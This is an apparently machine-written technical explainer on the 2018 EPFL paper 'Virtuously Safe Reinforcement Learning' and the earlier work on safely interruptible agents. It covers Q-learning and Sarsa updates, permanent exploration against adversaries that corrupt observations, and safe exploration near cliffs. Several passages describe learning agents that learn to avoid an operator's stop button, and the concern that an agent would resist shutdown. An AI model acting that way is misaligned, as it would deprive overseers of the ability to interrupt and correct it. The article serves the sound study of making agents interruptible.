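# "Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning" (2018) by Åslund, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Maurer

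## How interruptions can mislead a learning agent: the work of 2016 and 2017

*Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is a theoretical paper by Henrik Åslund, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui and Alexandre Maurer of EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. It studies agents that learn by trial and error under an operator who can interrupt them. It mainly proposes that such an agent should never stop taking some random actions, because an adversary or a fault may corrupt what it perceives. A month later, Åslund submitted a revised version with the same title as a master's thesis (2018), which Guerraoui supervised and Maurer and El Mhamdi advised.

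The paper builds on two earlier papers about interruption, which build on the standard theory of reinforcement learning. An agent moves through a set of states. At each step it takes an action, receives a number called the reward and lands in a new state. The new state may be random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. This model is called a Markov decision process. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and the choice may also be random. The aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35.

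At the start, the agent knows neither the odds nor the rewards. The relevant algorithms keep a table of Q-values, one for each pair of state and action. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total discounted future reward from taking that action in that state. The action with the highest Q-value in the current state is called the greedy action. An agent that always took the greedy action would never find out that one of its low estimates was wrong, so it has to explore. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks uniformly at random from all actions with probability ε and takes the greedy action otherwise. The random pick can also be the greedy action, so with five actions and ε = 0.1 the agent acts greedily 92% of the time.

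Random actions reduce reward, so in standard theory the agent gradually stops taking them. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, gave the condition that the interruption papers adopted, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". The agent must try every action infinitely often in every state it keeps visiting, but its policy must become fully greedy in the limit. Both are possible if the probability ε of a random action is c/n after n visits to a state, for some c between 0 and 1. Then ε shrinks to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the agent never stops trying random actions entirely. An agent with a fixed ε can keep adapting to a changing world, but its actions never settle on the optimum.

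### Two update rules and a button

Suppose action a in state s has just brought reward r and new state s′. Q-learning then changes one entry of the table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ open to the agent in s′, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate. Sarsa(0), whose name comes from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, has almost the same rule:

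Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. (The 2018 paper prints both rules without γ, evidently a slip, since its definition of the goal includes it.)

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it estimates the value of the best possible behaviour, however the agent is currently behaving. Sarsa is on-policy and estimates the value of the agent's own behaviour, including its random actions. The two methods can therefore lead to different choices. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example with γ = 0.9 in which one action is better for an agent that never explores (75.8 against 74.9) and the other is better for an agent that explores half the time (58.8 against 58.6), because a random action in the next state can reduce the return. For the same reason, in a standard exercise where an agent walks along a cliff, a Sarsa agent keeps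 its distance from the edge, while a Q-learning agent walks close to it and sometimes falls off.

In the next example, an operator takes the place of the cliff. A delivery robot stands at a junction, with γ = 1 for simplicity. The direct road leads to a gate, where driving on earns 10 and stopping earns 0. A detour earns 7. Half the time, an operator at the gate presses a button that forces the robot to stop. Under Sarsa, the value of the direct road is an average over what the robot did at the gate, including the stops, so the estimate settles around 5. The robot therefore learns to take the detour and avoid the one place where the operator can stop it. Under Q-learning, the update uses the best entry for the gate, which is 10 for driving on, even when the robot had to stop, so the direct road keeps its value of 10.

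This works only because the button changes the robot's action and leaves the rewards alone. If the operator let the robot drive on but withheld the reward half the time, driving on would be worth 5 on average, and Q-learning would choose the detour too. The Q-learning robot averages 5 a trip when it could have had 7 by taking the detour. This loss is deliberate, because an agent that maximized its reward under interruptions would avoid them.

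### Orseau and Armstrong's definition

Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked this out in general in their 2016 paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*. The paper starts with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors and sort. Their remedy is to make the interruption look like the robot's own choice by having it follow a different policy for a while, without changing its rewards or observations. EPFL's news item *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, about the later EPFL work, wrongly describes the 2016 method as weighting the robot's reward by the chance of rain, and the gate example shows that the difference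 matters.

Their interruption scheme has a function I, which is 1 in situations that call for an interruption and 0 in those that do not (values in between are possible), an interruption policy such as "stop moving", and a number θ between 0 and 1. If π is the agent's own policy, the policy it actually follows is

INT(π)(a | s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

θ is the probability that the agent obeys once the operator has pressed the button, not how often the operator presses it. It starts below 1 because, if the operator always intervened at the gate and the robot always obeyed, the robot would never drive on there and never learn about the 10. θ then rises to 1, slowly enough to leave room for exploration. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient sets ε to c/√n and θ to 1 − c′/√n after n visits to a state. The chance that the agent both ignores the button and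 explores is then cc′/n, and those chances still add up to infinity. With c′ = 1, the agent ignores one signal in ten after 100 visits to a state and one in a hundred after 10,000, which is a real drawback when a dangerous machine is in early training.

The definition of safe interruptibility supposes that interruptions stop permanently at time t, after the agent has built up a history under interruption. It then compares the reward the agent's own policy would be expected to bring from that point on with the reward expected from the optimal policy. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any function I and any interruption policy, some sequence of θ rising to 1 makes the gap between these rewards vanish as t grows. The strong version requires the gap itself to go to zero, while the weak version requires this only of its average over time.

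Q-learning passes the strong version of the test if the agent explores enough, rewards are bounded, and there are finitely many states, each always reachable from the others. Sarsa fails even the weak version. The counter-example has two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0.9 per step, or earn 1 by moving to the second state. It earns another 1 on the way back unless an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. Without interruptions, going back and forth is worth 2 and staying put is worth 1.8. Once the agent obeys interruptions at least half the time, going back and forth is worth less than 1.75, so a Sarsa agent learns to stay put and remains 0.2 below the value it could get without interruptions.

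Safe-Sarsa makes a small repair by drawing the a′ in the update afresh from the agent's own policy π, instead of using the action that the interruption forced on the agent. The robot still stops at the gate, but it updates its table as if it had done what it would normally do. With that change, Sarsa passes the same test as Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weak version for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment, though no computer could run it. They offer it as a counter-example to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. They leave open whether every learning algorithm has such an easy repair, and name methods that search directly over policies as a doubtful case.

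### Several agents at once

A year later the EPFL group took up the case of several learners in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui, Hadrien Hendrikx and Maurer. The paper gives the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam sits in the first car and often takes over to brake, while Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. But Adam does not dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Since braking slows both cars, Bob's car does best by tailgating and accepting the small penalty. Adam then can't brake even when it snows and he needs to. Bob's car was never interrupted, but it learned from the interruptions of Adam's car. Giving each car a learning rule that is safe for a single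 agent would not prevent this.

In the same example, Adam might be ill-intentioned and brake in a pattern meant to teach Bob's car something dangerous. El Mhamdi and colleagues call such an operator Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may behave arbitrarily badly, and their guarantees hold against any pattern of interruptions. The group was therefore already considering an adversary before 2018, but that adversary could do harm only by interrupting the agent.

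The 2016 definition does not carry over well, because it measures the agent against an optimal policy. With several learners the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and most algorithms come with no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. *Dynamic* safe interruptibility therefore concerns the single learning step and has two conditions. The first is that some sequence of θ rising to 1 still lets the agents visit every state and try every action there again and again, for ever. The second is that, given everyone's current Q-values, the state and the action, the probabilities for an agent's next Q-values do not depend on θ:

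P(next Q | current Q-values, s, a, θ) = P(next Q | current Q-values, s, a)

This guarantee is weaker in one respect, as the paper acknowledges. Interruptions can still determine which entries of the table the agents update most often, and where several equilibria exist, they may steer the group towards one of them. In a public review for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, a reviewer asked whether either definition implies the other. The main text has no theorem on this question.

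Whether a group of agents meets the conditions depends on what the agents can observe. Joint action learners observe every agent's actions and keep a Q-value for each combination of actions. Q-learning meets the conditions for these learners, provided exploration fades slowly, because its update depends only on what follows a given combination, and an interruption changes only which combination occurs. Plain Sarsa fails here too, because its update uses the next action, which the interruption may have determined.

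Even Q-learning fails for independent learners, which keep Q-values only for their own actions. The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. If the second agent currently prefers 1, the first earns the reward for playing 0 only when the second picks 0 while exploring and is not interrupted, which has probability (ε/2)(1 − θ). With an exploration rate of ε = 0.2, that is 10% if the agents never obey the button (θ = 0) and 1% if they obey it nine times in ten (θ = 0.9). The first agent cannot observe why its reward has become rarer, so it attributes the change to the environment.

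The remedy is to tell each agent, after every step, whether any agent was interrupted, so that all of them can drop interrupted steps from their experience. Deleting data can bias what an agent learns, however. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a note on an example that both papers cite, shows this for whole episodes. Suppose an action leads equally often to an outcome worth 1 and an outcome worth 0, and the operator always interrupts at the bad one. An agent that discards every interrupted episode will value the action at 1 instead of one half. The EPFL method avoids this bias because it drops single steps, and the chance of an interruption at a step does not depend on what the step leads to. One of the NIPS reviewers doubted a line in the appendix proof of this, but the claim holds because, on the steps that remain, every agent chose by its own policy, exactly as it would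 have without an operator.

In the car example, this means Bob's car must be told whenever Adam takes over, and El Mhamdi and colleagues accept that this would require a common communication standard. The logarithmic schedule in their exploration theorem, with ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, works but is very slow. With c′ = 1, an agent still ignores about 7% of signals after a million steps. The alternative schedule, based on visit counts, looks faulty as printed. For a single agent, the chance of both ignoring the button and exploring would shrink as 1/n² after n visits. The sum of those chances is finite, so exploration could stop. The paper contains no experiments, and its theorems cover Q-values in a table, not the neural networks that larger problems require.

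Both papers assume that the agent knows which state it is in, and the 2017 paper states this explicitly. A malicious Adam can brake at the worst moment, but he cannot make Bob's car register an empty road where there is a truck. Åslund and colleagues dropped this assumption by letting an adversary alter what the agent observes. They also dropped the assumption that the operator can intervene everywhere, which they regard as implicit in the earlier work. The earlier theorems do not need it, since the initiation function I may be zero in some states, but neither earlier paper considers an agent that comes to harm where the operator cannot reach it. An agent that mistakes such a state for a familiar one and always takes the greedy action can repeat the same mistake forever. This called into question the last inherited assumption, that a fully trained agent should be fully greedy.

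## May 2018: an adversary corrupts what the agent sees

Åslund and colleagues add a third party to the agent and the operator, which they call the adversary. The term also covers sensor errors, software bugs and disturbances in the environment. Agents that face large problems perceive the world through neural networks, which small changes to the input can fool. In one well-known case, changing a few pixels made a classifier mistake turtles for rifles. The adversary might also attack where the operator cannot intervene, or try to influence the operator directly. In the paper's example, someone slips faster music into a car's playlist so that the person inside is less inclined to interrupt. The formal model covers only false observations and states where the operator cannot interrupt the agent, not influence on the operator.

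The paper's motivating story is about a self-driving car that receives traffic reports by radio. An attacker broadcasts false reports of jams on the main roads. A fully greedy car predictably turns onto a small forest road, where the attacker is waiting. If the car sometimes picks another route at random, the attacker cannot be sure where it will go, though the car's trips will occasionally be slower. But randomness helps less here than it may seem, because a car that picks another route on 2% of its trips still drives into the ambush 98% of the time. A little randomness helps much more against a trap that the agent gets many chances to leave, like the one in the paper's formal example.

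As evidence, the paper cites an experiment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built small grid environments that each pose one safety problem. In the one about adversaries, the agent starts in a room with two boxes and has to guess which holds a reward. In the red room, a foe predicts the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to pick. In the green room, a friend puts it in the box the agent is most likely to pick, and in the white room the placement is random. The team trained agents separately in each room for a million steps, with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

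One of the agents, Rainbow, is a form of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Its exploration rate ε fell steadily from 1 to 0.01 over 900,000 steps. In the red room, Rainbow learned to keep walking up against the wall until a random action took it left or right, which the adversary could not predict. This worked reasonably well at first, but poorly once ε was small, because at ε = 0.01 a random step to the left or right comes once in 200 steps on average, and an episode lasts at most 100. The other agent, A2C, adjusts its action probabilities directly. It learned a random policy and did almost optimally in all three rooms.

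Åslund and colleagues cite the experiment only for the finding that ε-greedy agents cope worse with an adversary as ε shrinks. A2C's success is weaker support for their proposal. A2C learned how random to be because it trained against the adversary, and the best response to this adversary is to choose each box equally often, rather than to keep exploring a few percent of the time. The adversary also moves only the reward and doesn't change what the agent perceives.

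### The infected environment

The formal model starts from a Markov decision process in which the agent always observes the state it is in. From some time t′ on, this stops being certain for at least one state:

O(oᵢ | a, sᵢ) = 1 for every state sᵢ, before t′

O(oᵢ | a, sᵢ) < 1 for some state sᵢ, from t′ on

O is the probability that the agent makes the matching observation oᵢ after action a brings it to state sᵢ. The paper calls the environment "susceptible" before t′ and "infected" afterwards. The rewards and the effects of actions stay the same.

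An infected environment is a special case of a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for an agent with incomplete information about its state. Agents in such models usually keep track of how likely they are to be in each state. Åslund and colleagues leave out these estimates because, they argue, in the worst case the agent could not trust them either.

The definition of infection is broad. It covers both a sensor that misreads one state once in a million steps and an attacker who controls every observation. The model doesn't specify the adversary's goal, budget or strategy, which makes it hard to prove anything about what happens after t′.

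### A trap with three states

The paper's main example closely resembles the three-state example of Singh and colleagues, and one appendix still uses their names for the actions. The paper adds an interruption and a false observation.

| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| x | go to y, +15 | stay in x, −1 |
| y | go to z, +0.1 | go to x, +0.1 |
| z | stay in z, −30 | go to y, +16 |

The operator can interrupt the agent only in y, where the interruption makes it take a third action, c, worth 0. (Strictly, y is a pair of states, one with the interruption signal and one without.)

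With intact perception and no random actions, the agent does best by alternating between y and z, which earns an average of 8.05 per step. The infection then makes z look like y. Because the agent has learned to take action a in y, it now takes a in z, loses 30, stays in z and again observes y. The operator cannot stop the agent because it is not really in y, and a greedy agent with a fixed table never leaves z.

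An agent that takes the other action often enough does leave. The paper mentions that there is a threshold but doesn't calculate it, though it follows from the paper's rewards. Let ψ be the probability that the agent takes the non-greedy action. In the healthy environment, a step in z brings 16(1 − ψ) − 30ψ = 16 − 46ψ on average, and a step in x brings 15(1 − ψ) − ψ = 15 − 16ψ. The agent returns to y with probability 1 − ψ from either state, so the comparison depends only on these two amounts, whatever the discount factor. They are equal at ψ = 1/30, and above that x is the better destination. For an ε-greedy agent the threshold is ε = 1/15, since a random pick between the two actions is greedy half the time.

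| ψ | Average reward per step, healthy | Average reward per step, infected, no interruptions | Average steps to leave z when infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.05 | −30 | never leaves |
| 0.02 | 7.66 | −28.5 | 50 |
| 0.04 | 7.37 | 7.37 | about 1 |

At ψ = 0.02, the agent gives up about 5% of its normal reward and in return leaves z after 50 steps on average. This alone achieves almost nothing, because the agent usually takes a again once it is back in y, so it soon returns to z and spends 98% of its time there. Leaving helps only if the operator then interrupts the agent in y. If the operator does so at the first opportunity and the agent obeys, the agent loses about 1,450 in reward on average from one stay in z, which is what it earns in about 190 healthy steps. This fits the paper's argument that greediness is dangerous because it keeps the agent from reaching a situation where the operator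 can undo the harm.

At ψ = 0.04 the agent is protected in a different way. It has learned to go to x, so it usually takes b when it observes y. Since b is also the way out of z, the infection then changes nothing. This protection is luck, because if the adversary made x look like y instead, the same agent would stay in x for 25 steps at a time and lose 1 on nearly all of them.

The example also depends on the agent having stopped learning, or nearly so. If it keeps updating its table, each loss of 30 lowers its estimate for taking a in what it perceives as y. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, three such steps make b the greedy action, so even a greedy agent leaves z. The trap is therefore most serious for an agent whose designers froze its table after training, or one with a tiny learning rate. If the rate is 1/n and the agent has already updated this entry a million times, the correction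 takes about 24,000 steps, far more than the 50 needed when ψ = 0.02.

### Randomness that never fades

To turn the idea into a learning rule, Åslund and colleagues split ε into two parts. The part for learning shrinks to zero as usual, while the part for robustness stays constant. They then measure randomness by the share of non-greedy actions. For an ε-greedy agent with |A| actions, this share is

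ψ = ε − ε/|A|

The value that ψ approaches over time, written ψ∞, is the agent's permanent randomness.

The old requirement, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", now becomes "ψ∞-non-greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". It has four conditions:

- The agent visits every state infinitely often and tries every action there infinitely often.
- In the limit, the learning problem has exactly one optimal solution.
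- ψ tends to ψ∞.
- ψ always stays between its starting value and ψ∞.

If ψ∞ is 0, the new requirement is meant to reduce to the old one, although some exploration rules satisfy the old one but fail the new one.

The update rule has to change as well. Ordinary Q-learning ignores the agent's future random actions, while the 2018 version takes them into account. The simplest case is rank-based exploration, where the probability of an action depends only on the rank of its Q-value (ε-greedy exploration is one example). The final Q-values then satisfy

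Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[T(1) Q₁(s′) + T(2) Q₂(s′) + …]

R(s, a) is the expected reward, and Qᵢ(s′) is the i-th highest Q-value in the next state s′. T(i) is the probability that the agent takes the i-th ranked action once learning has finished. E averages over the possible next states. With T(1) = 1, only the best action counts, and the equation becomes ordinary Q-learning. The weights T(i) come from the agent's policy, not from the interruptions, so the change preserves safe interruptibility.

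By Theorem 4.1, the Q-values converge to the solution of this equation, or of its counterpart for other suitable exploration rules. The theorem applies when there are finitely many states, each reachable from all the others, rewards are bounded and Q-values are stored in a table. The learning rates for each entry must sum to infinity and their squares to a finite number, so that learning never stops but random fluctuations die out. The agent must use Q-learning, Safe-Sarsa or, if nobody interrupts it, plain Sarsa, and its exploration must meet the four conditions above. The environment must also stay susceptible, meaning the infection never occurs.

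One more assumption concerns the operation that combines the Q-values of the next state into a single number. It must be a non-expansion: if no Q-value changes by more than d, the combined number may not change by more than d either. The maximum has this property, and so does an average weighted by rank. (The appendix prints the definition with an additional factor below 1, which even the maximum would fail. The proof for rank-based exploration uses the correct property.)

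The proof tracks the distance between the current table and the final one. If the exploration probabilities had already reached their final values, the expected error of each update's target would be at most γ times the largest error in the current table, because the average is a non-expansion and the next state's value is discounted by γ. The probabilities are still changing, which adds a second error, but this error vanishes as they settle. A standard lemma on random processes then implies that the distance goes to zero with probability 1. Singh and colleagues had already proved convergence for rank-based exploration with fixed probabilities, and the new result extends this to probabilities that change during training.

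An appendix gives a counterexample to show why the probabilities must settle. In the three-state environment, the agent's randomness switches at every step between a value below the threshold, where z is the better destination, and one above it, where x is better. The paper concludes that the Q-values oscillate too. The example fails as stated because the learning rates shrink to zero, so the Q-values soon change too little in one step to follow the switching. They do oscillate if the agent keeps each level of randomness for much longer than the previous one, say ten times as long, so the paper is still right that the probabilities must settle.

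The agent therefore learns the behaviour that is best given its permanent randomness, which may differ from the best behaviour without it. In the three-state example, it learns to go to z if ψ∞ is 0.02 and to x if ψ∞ is 0.04.

### What is left after the infection

The paper's abstract claims that the more likely an agent is to end up acting optimally, the less likely it is to get out of a danger that the adversary has created. The three-state example partly supports this for small values of ψ. With any ψ above zero, the agent eventually leaves z with probability 1, so more randomness shortens the wait but doesn't make escape more likely. At ψ = 0.001, the agent loses only about 0.02 a step in the healthy environment but needs 1,000 steps to leave z.

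The paper doesn't prove the claim beyond the example. Theorem 4.1 applies only while perception is intact, and no theorem limits the time to escape or the loss after an infection. The time to escape depends heavily on the trap. If leaving z took two non-greedy actions in a row, the average wait at ψ = 0.02 would be 2,550 steps instead of 50. In the thesis version, Åslund adds that an infected agent may still end up in an unsafe state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) gives a bound on the loss from altered observations, under conditions on how much they change the agent's behaviour.

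A designer who expected the agent to mistake z for y could also protect it without randomness, by making it take b whenever it observes y. This rule earns 7.55 a step both before and after the infection. The case for randomness is strongest when nobody knows in advance which states the agent will confuse, or when the confused states require opposite actions.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994), which Åslund and colleagues do not cite, analyses the case of opposite actions. It studies agents that have no memory and cannot tell some states apart. In one example, two states look identical, but the right action in one is the wrong action in the other. The right action moves the agent to the other state and earns a reward of R, while the wrong action leaves it where it is and gives a reward of −R.

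An agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once and then loses R at every step, much like the agent stuck in z. An agent that tosses a coin averages 0. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is at best −8R for the first agent and 0 for the second, while an agent that could tell the states apart would get 10R. Since R can be any size, a random policy can beat every deterministic one by any amount, and confusing two states can still lose the agent any amount of reward. So for agents without memory, any general limit on the loss after an infection must depend on the size of the rewards. An agent with just enough memory to alternate between the two actions would get at least 8R.

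Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan propose that the agent should search for the best random policy given the states it cannot tell apart. Their companion paper, *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, gives a method. The agent estimates how good each action is for each observation, averaged over the states that could have produced that observation. It then shifts its probabilities towards the better actions until no small change improves its average reward, and in this way learns how random its policy should be.

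In the 2018 paper, the designer chooses ψ∞ before any confusion exists. This works without a warning, but the theory doesn't connect the chosen value to what an attack would require. In the 1994 example, an agent with ψ = 0.02 would still lose 0.92R a step, because only an even split between the two actions eliminates the loss.

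## Combining resilience, safe exploration and interruption: the preprint and its revision

The permanent randomness ψ∞ sets how often the agent acts at random, but not which random actions it takes. These actions should be hard for an adversary to predict, but an agent at the edge of a cliff should never step over it, and the Q-values must still converge. Åslund and colleagues compare five exploration rules against these three requirements and keep two.

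In the table, m is the number of actions. T is a list of probabilities, highest first, which the designer sets in advance. β and ω control how strongly the agent favours actions with high Q-values.

| Rule | Probability of an action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 1 − ε + ε/m for the greedy action, ε/m for each other action | Out: keeps trying fatal actions |
| Boltzmann | exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), summed over all actions b | Out: Q-values may not converge |
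| Mellowmax | as Boltzmann, but the agent computes β from ω in each state | Out: uneven unless almost wholly random |
| Rank-based | T(i) for the action with the i-th highest Q-value | Kept |
| Rank-based/mellowmax hybrid | T(1) for the greedy action; the others share 1 − T(1) by the mellowmax rule | Kept |

Epsilon-greedy exploration is one case of the rank-based rule, so its failure rules out one choice of T and leaves the others open.

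### Why Boltzmann exploration drops out

Theorem 4.1 requires a non-expansion, but the Boltzmann average is not one because it can change by more than the Q-values do. With β = 1, the average of the Q-values 0 and 2 is 1.76, and the average of 0 and 3 is 2.86. Raising the higher Q-value by 1 raises the average by 1.10 because that Q-value also gets more weight.

This can prevent the learned Q-values from converging. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Asadi and Littman constructed a small environment with γ = 0.98 in which, for a range of β, two different sets of Q-values satisfy the update equation. When they ran Sarsa there with β = 16.55, its estimates kept jumping between the two sets.

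The problem concerns Boltzmann exploration that stays random forever. Singh and colleagues proved that if β grows slowly enough, the agent becomes greedy in the limit but never stops exploring. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) gives performance guarantees for Q-learning when β grows logarithmically with time.

Åslund and colleagues also consider mixing a constant share of uniformly random actions with a Boltzmann rule that becomes greedy over time. This mixture ends up as ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration, but they dismiss it because they mistakenly claim it would end up choosing only between the two best actions. The thesis repeats this mistake.

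Asadi and Littman proposed mellowmax as a replacement for the Boltzmann average:

mm(s) = (1/ω) log[(1/m) Σ exp(ωQ(s, a))]

Mellowmax approaches the maximum as ω grows and the plain average as ω goes to 0. It is always a non-expansion, so it passes the convergence test. With ω = 1, raising the Q-value from 2 to 3 in the example above raises the result by only 0.92. To choose an action, the agent finds the β at which the Boltzmann average of its Q-values equals mm(s), then uses the Boltzmann probabilities for that β. Mellowmax converges, but Åslund and colleagues reject it on other grounds.

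### Leaving the adversary without a plan B

Suppose an agent has five actions and ψ = 0.08, which for an epsilon-greedy agent means ε = 0.1. It could give the whole 8% to its second-best action. An adversary would then need plans for only the greedy action and the second-best one. If the only way out of a trap were the fifth-ranked action, the agent would never find it. An agent that gave each non-greedy action 2% would find it after 50 steps on average.

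The paper's notion of resilience captures this through the variance of the non-greedy probabilities:

σ² = average of (π(a | s) − ψ/(m − 1))² over the non-greedy actions

An even spread has σ² = 0, while giving everything to the second-best action has σ² = 0.0012. Under Definition 5.1 of the preprint, the rule with the larger σ has the higher resilience. This is evidently a mistake, since the surrounding text treats a smaller σ as better. Åslund's thesis of 29 June 2018 corrects the direction of the inequality and renames the property "contingency resilience".

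Mellowmax does badly on this measure because a single β sets both how greedy the agent is and how it divides its random actions. If the five Q-values are equally spaced and the agent is greedy 92% of the time, the second-best action gets about 7.4%, the third 0.6% and the last 0.004%. Lowering β evens out these shares but also makes the greedy action less likely, until the agent acts almost entirely at random.

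The hybrid separates the two decisions. The designer fixes T(1), the probability of the greedy action, and the agent applies mellowmax to the other m − 1 actions:

mm′(s) = (1/ω) log[(1/(m − 1)) Σ exp(ωQ(s, a))], summed over the non-greedy actions

The update rule then values the next state at T(1) times its highest Q-value plus 1 − T(1) times mm′. A non-greedy action has probability

π(a | s) = (1 − T(1)) exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

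where the sum again covers the non-greedy actions, and β makes their weighted average equal to mm′. The preprint gives only the update rule. Åslund derived these action probabilities in the thesis.

The preprint's proof that the hybrid is resilient wrongly has the spread becoming even as ω goes to infinity. In that limit, mellowmax becomes the maximum and the second-best action gets the whole 8%. The thesis corrects the limit to ω going to 0, which does make the spread even. But the thesis also introduces an error, because its definition of mm′ omits the factor 1/(m − 1) that its proof uses. Without that factor, mm′ would be higher than every non-greedy Q-value, and no set of probabilities can produce such an average.

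As Åslund notes, the most resilient versions of both surviving rules are those closest to epsilon-greedy exploration. That is the rule that safety excludes.

### Keeping away from the cliff

In the paper's example, an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay put, and part of the grid is a rectangular cliff. With ψ = 0.08 and an even spread, an agent beside the cliff steps over the edge with probability 0.02. If it walks along the edge for ten steps, it has an 18% chance of falling. An epsilon-greedy agent can avoid this risk only by giving up random actions altogether.

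A rank-based agent can instead give its lowest rank a probability of 0, which leaves about 0.027 for each of the other three non-greedy actions. This makes the agent somewhat less resilient. σ² rises only to 0.00013, but the agent now has an action it never takes. If an adversary confuses it in a place where that action is the only way out, it can never leave.

The designer must also know how many ranks to bar. Barring one is enough for a rectangular cliff, because only one move from any square next to it leads over the edge. If the cliff had a notch where two moves were fatal, the agent would still take one of them with probability 0.027. And because the ranking follows average reward, an action that rarely causes disaster may rank second. A 1% chance of losing 100 lowers its Q-value by only 1.

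The hybrid avoids the counting because a fatal action has a very low Q-value and so gets a low probability. The value of ω determines how low that probability is. The next table applies the thesis's formula to an agent with T(1) = 0.92 and Q-values of 10, 9, 8, 7 and −100, where −100 is the Q-value of stepping off the cliff.

| ω | Second-best action | Third | Fourth | Stepping off the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
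| near 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.009 | 0.001 | practically 0 |

Here ω = 1 is a good compromise. But the right value depends on the scale of the Q-values, which the designer may not know before training. If every Q-value were ten times larger, ω = 1 would give the probabilities in the last row.

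Åslund proves that for any fixed ω above 0, the probability of a fatal action goes to 0 as the penalty for it grows. The decline can be slow because β shrinks as the penalty grows, an effect the proof omits. At ω = 0.1, changing the Q-value of the fall from −100 to −1,000 reduces the probability of falling from 0.0021 to 0.0002, so the expected loss from falling stays at about 0.2 per step.

### Critical states

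Both versions draw on *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008) by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, who wanted to let learning agents control gas turbines without wrecking them. They call a transition "fatal" if its reward is below a threshold. A state is "supercritical" if no policy starting there is guaranteed to avoid a fatal transition, and "critical" if the agent can still stay safe but has at least one action that is fatal or leads to a supercritical state.

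Their turbine simulation shows why supercritical states matter. More fuel means more power, but above a fuel level of 0.5 a damaging hum in the combustion chamber keeps growing. At a fuel level of 0.8 and a hum of 2.2, the reward is 2.4, well above the fatal threshold of −1. But the controller can lower the fuel by only 0.05 per step. Even if it does so every time, the reward falls below the threshold on the fifth step, and no other choice of fuel avoids this.

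The preprint counts actions that make a disaster unavoidable as unsafe. In the thesis, Åslund replaced this verbal definition with an explicit reward threshold and added critical states. The new definition depends only on the immediate reward, so in the turbine example only the final step would count as unsafe, although earlier steps might still fall among the barred ranks because of their low Q-values.

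The thesis also translates the reward threshold into a threshold for Q-values by dividing it by 1 − γ. For a negative threshold this is too lenient. With γ = 0.9, a reward threshold of −10 becomes a Q-value threshold of −100, so an action that costs 10 once and nothing afterwards passes as safe. (A further condition caps the chance that an action leads to an unsafe state. As printed, it applies to every action, so a grid with a real cliff would not meet it.)

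The more useful change lets the agent distribute its random actions differently in different states. It excludes the worst actions only in critical states and keeps an even distribution elsewhere. The preprint's formulas for interruption already allow T to vary with the observation, but its final theorem does not use this variation for safety.

The change lets the agent escape the three-state trap. If the agent barred its lower-ranked action everywhere, it would be fully greedy and could not escape from z. If it bars that action only in z, it still acts at random when it observes y, which lets it get out.

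But the agent chooses its spread based only on what it perceives. If an adversary makes the edge of a cliff look like open ground, the agent uses the spread for open ground, and even its greedy action may take it over the edge. The safety results, like Theorem 4.1, therefore hold only while perception is intact, as Åslund concedes in the thesis.

### How quickly the agent may become obedient

Random actions should stop when the operator presses the button, but, as in the 2016 work, θ, the probability of obeying, must rise to 1 slowly enough to leave room for exploration. On the n-th visit to a state where the operator interrupts it, the agent tries a given action of its own with at least this probability:

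(1 − θ) × (probability of the action under the agent's own policy)

These products must add up to infinity over all visits, as they do on the 1/√n schedule of Orseau and Armstrong. Theorem 7.1 of the 2018 paper extends that schedule to rank-based exploration:

θ = 1 − c′/√n

T(i) = T∞(i) + (1 − T∞(i)) T₁(i)/√n for every rank i below the first

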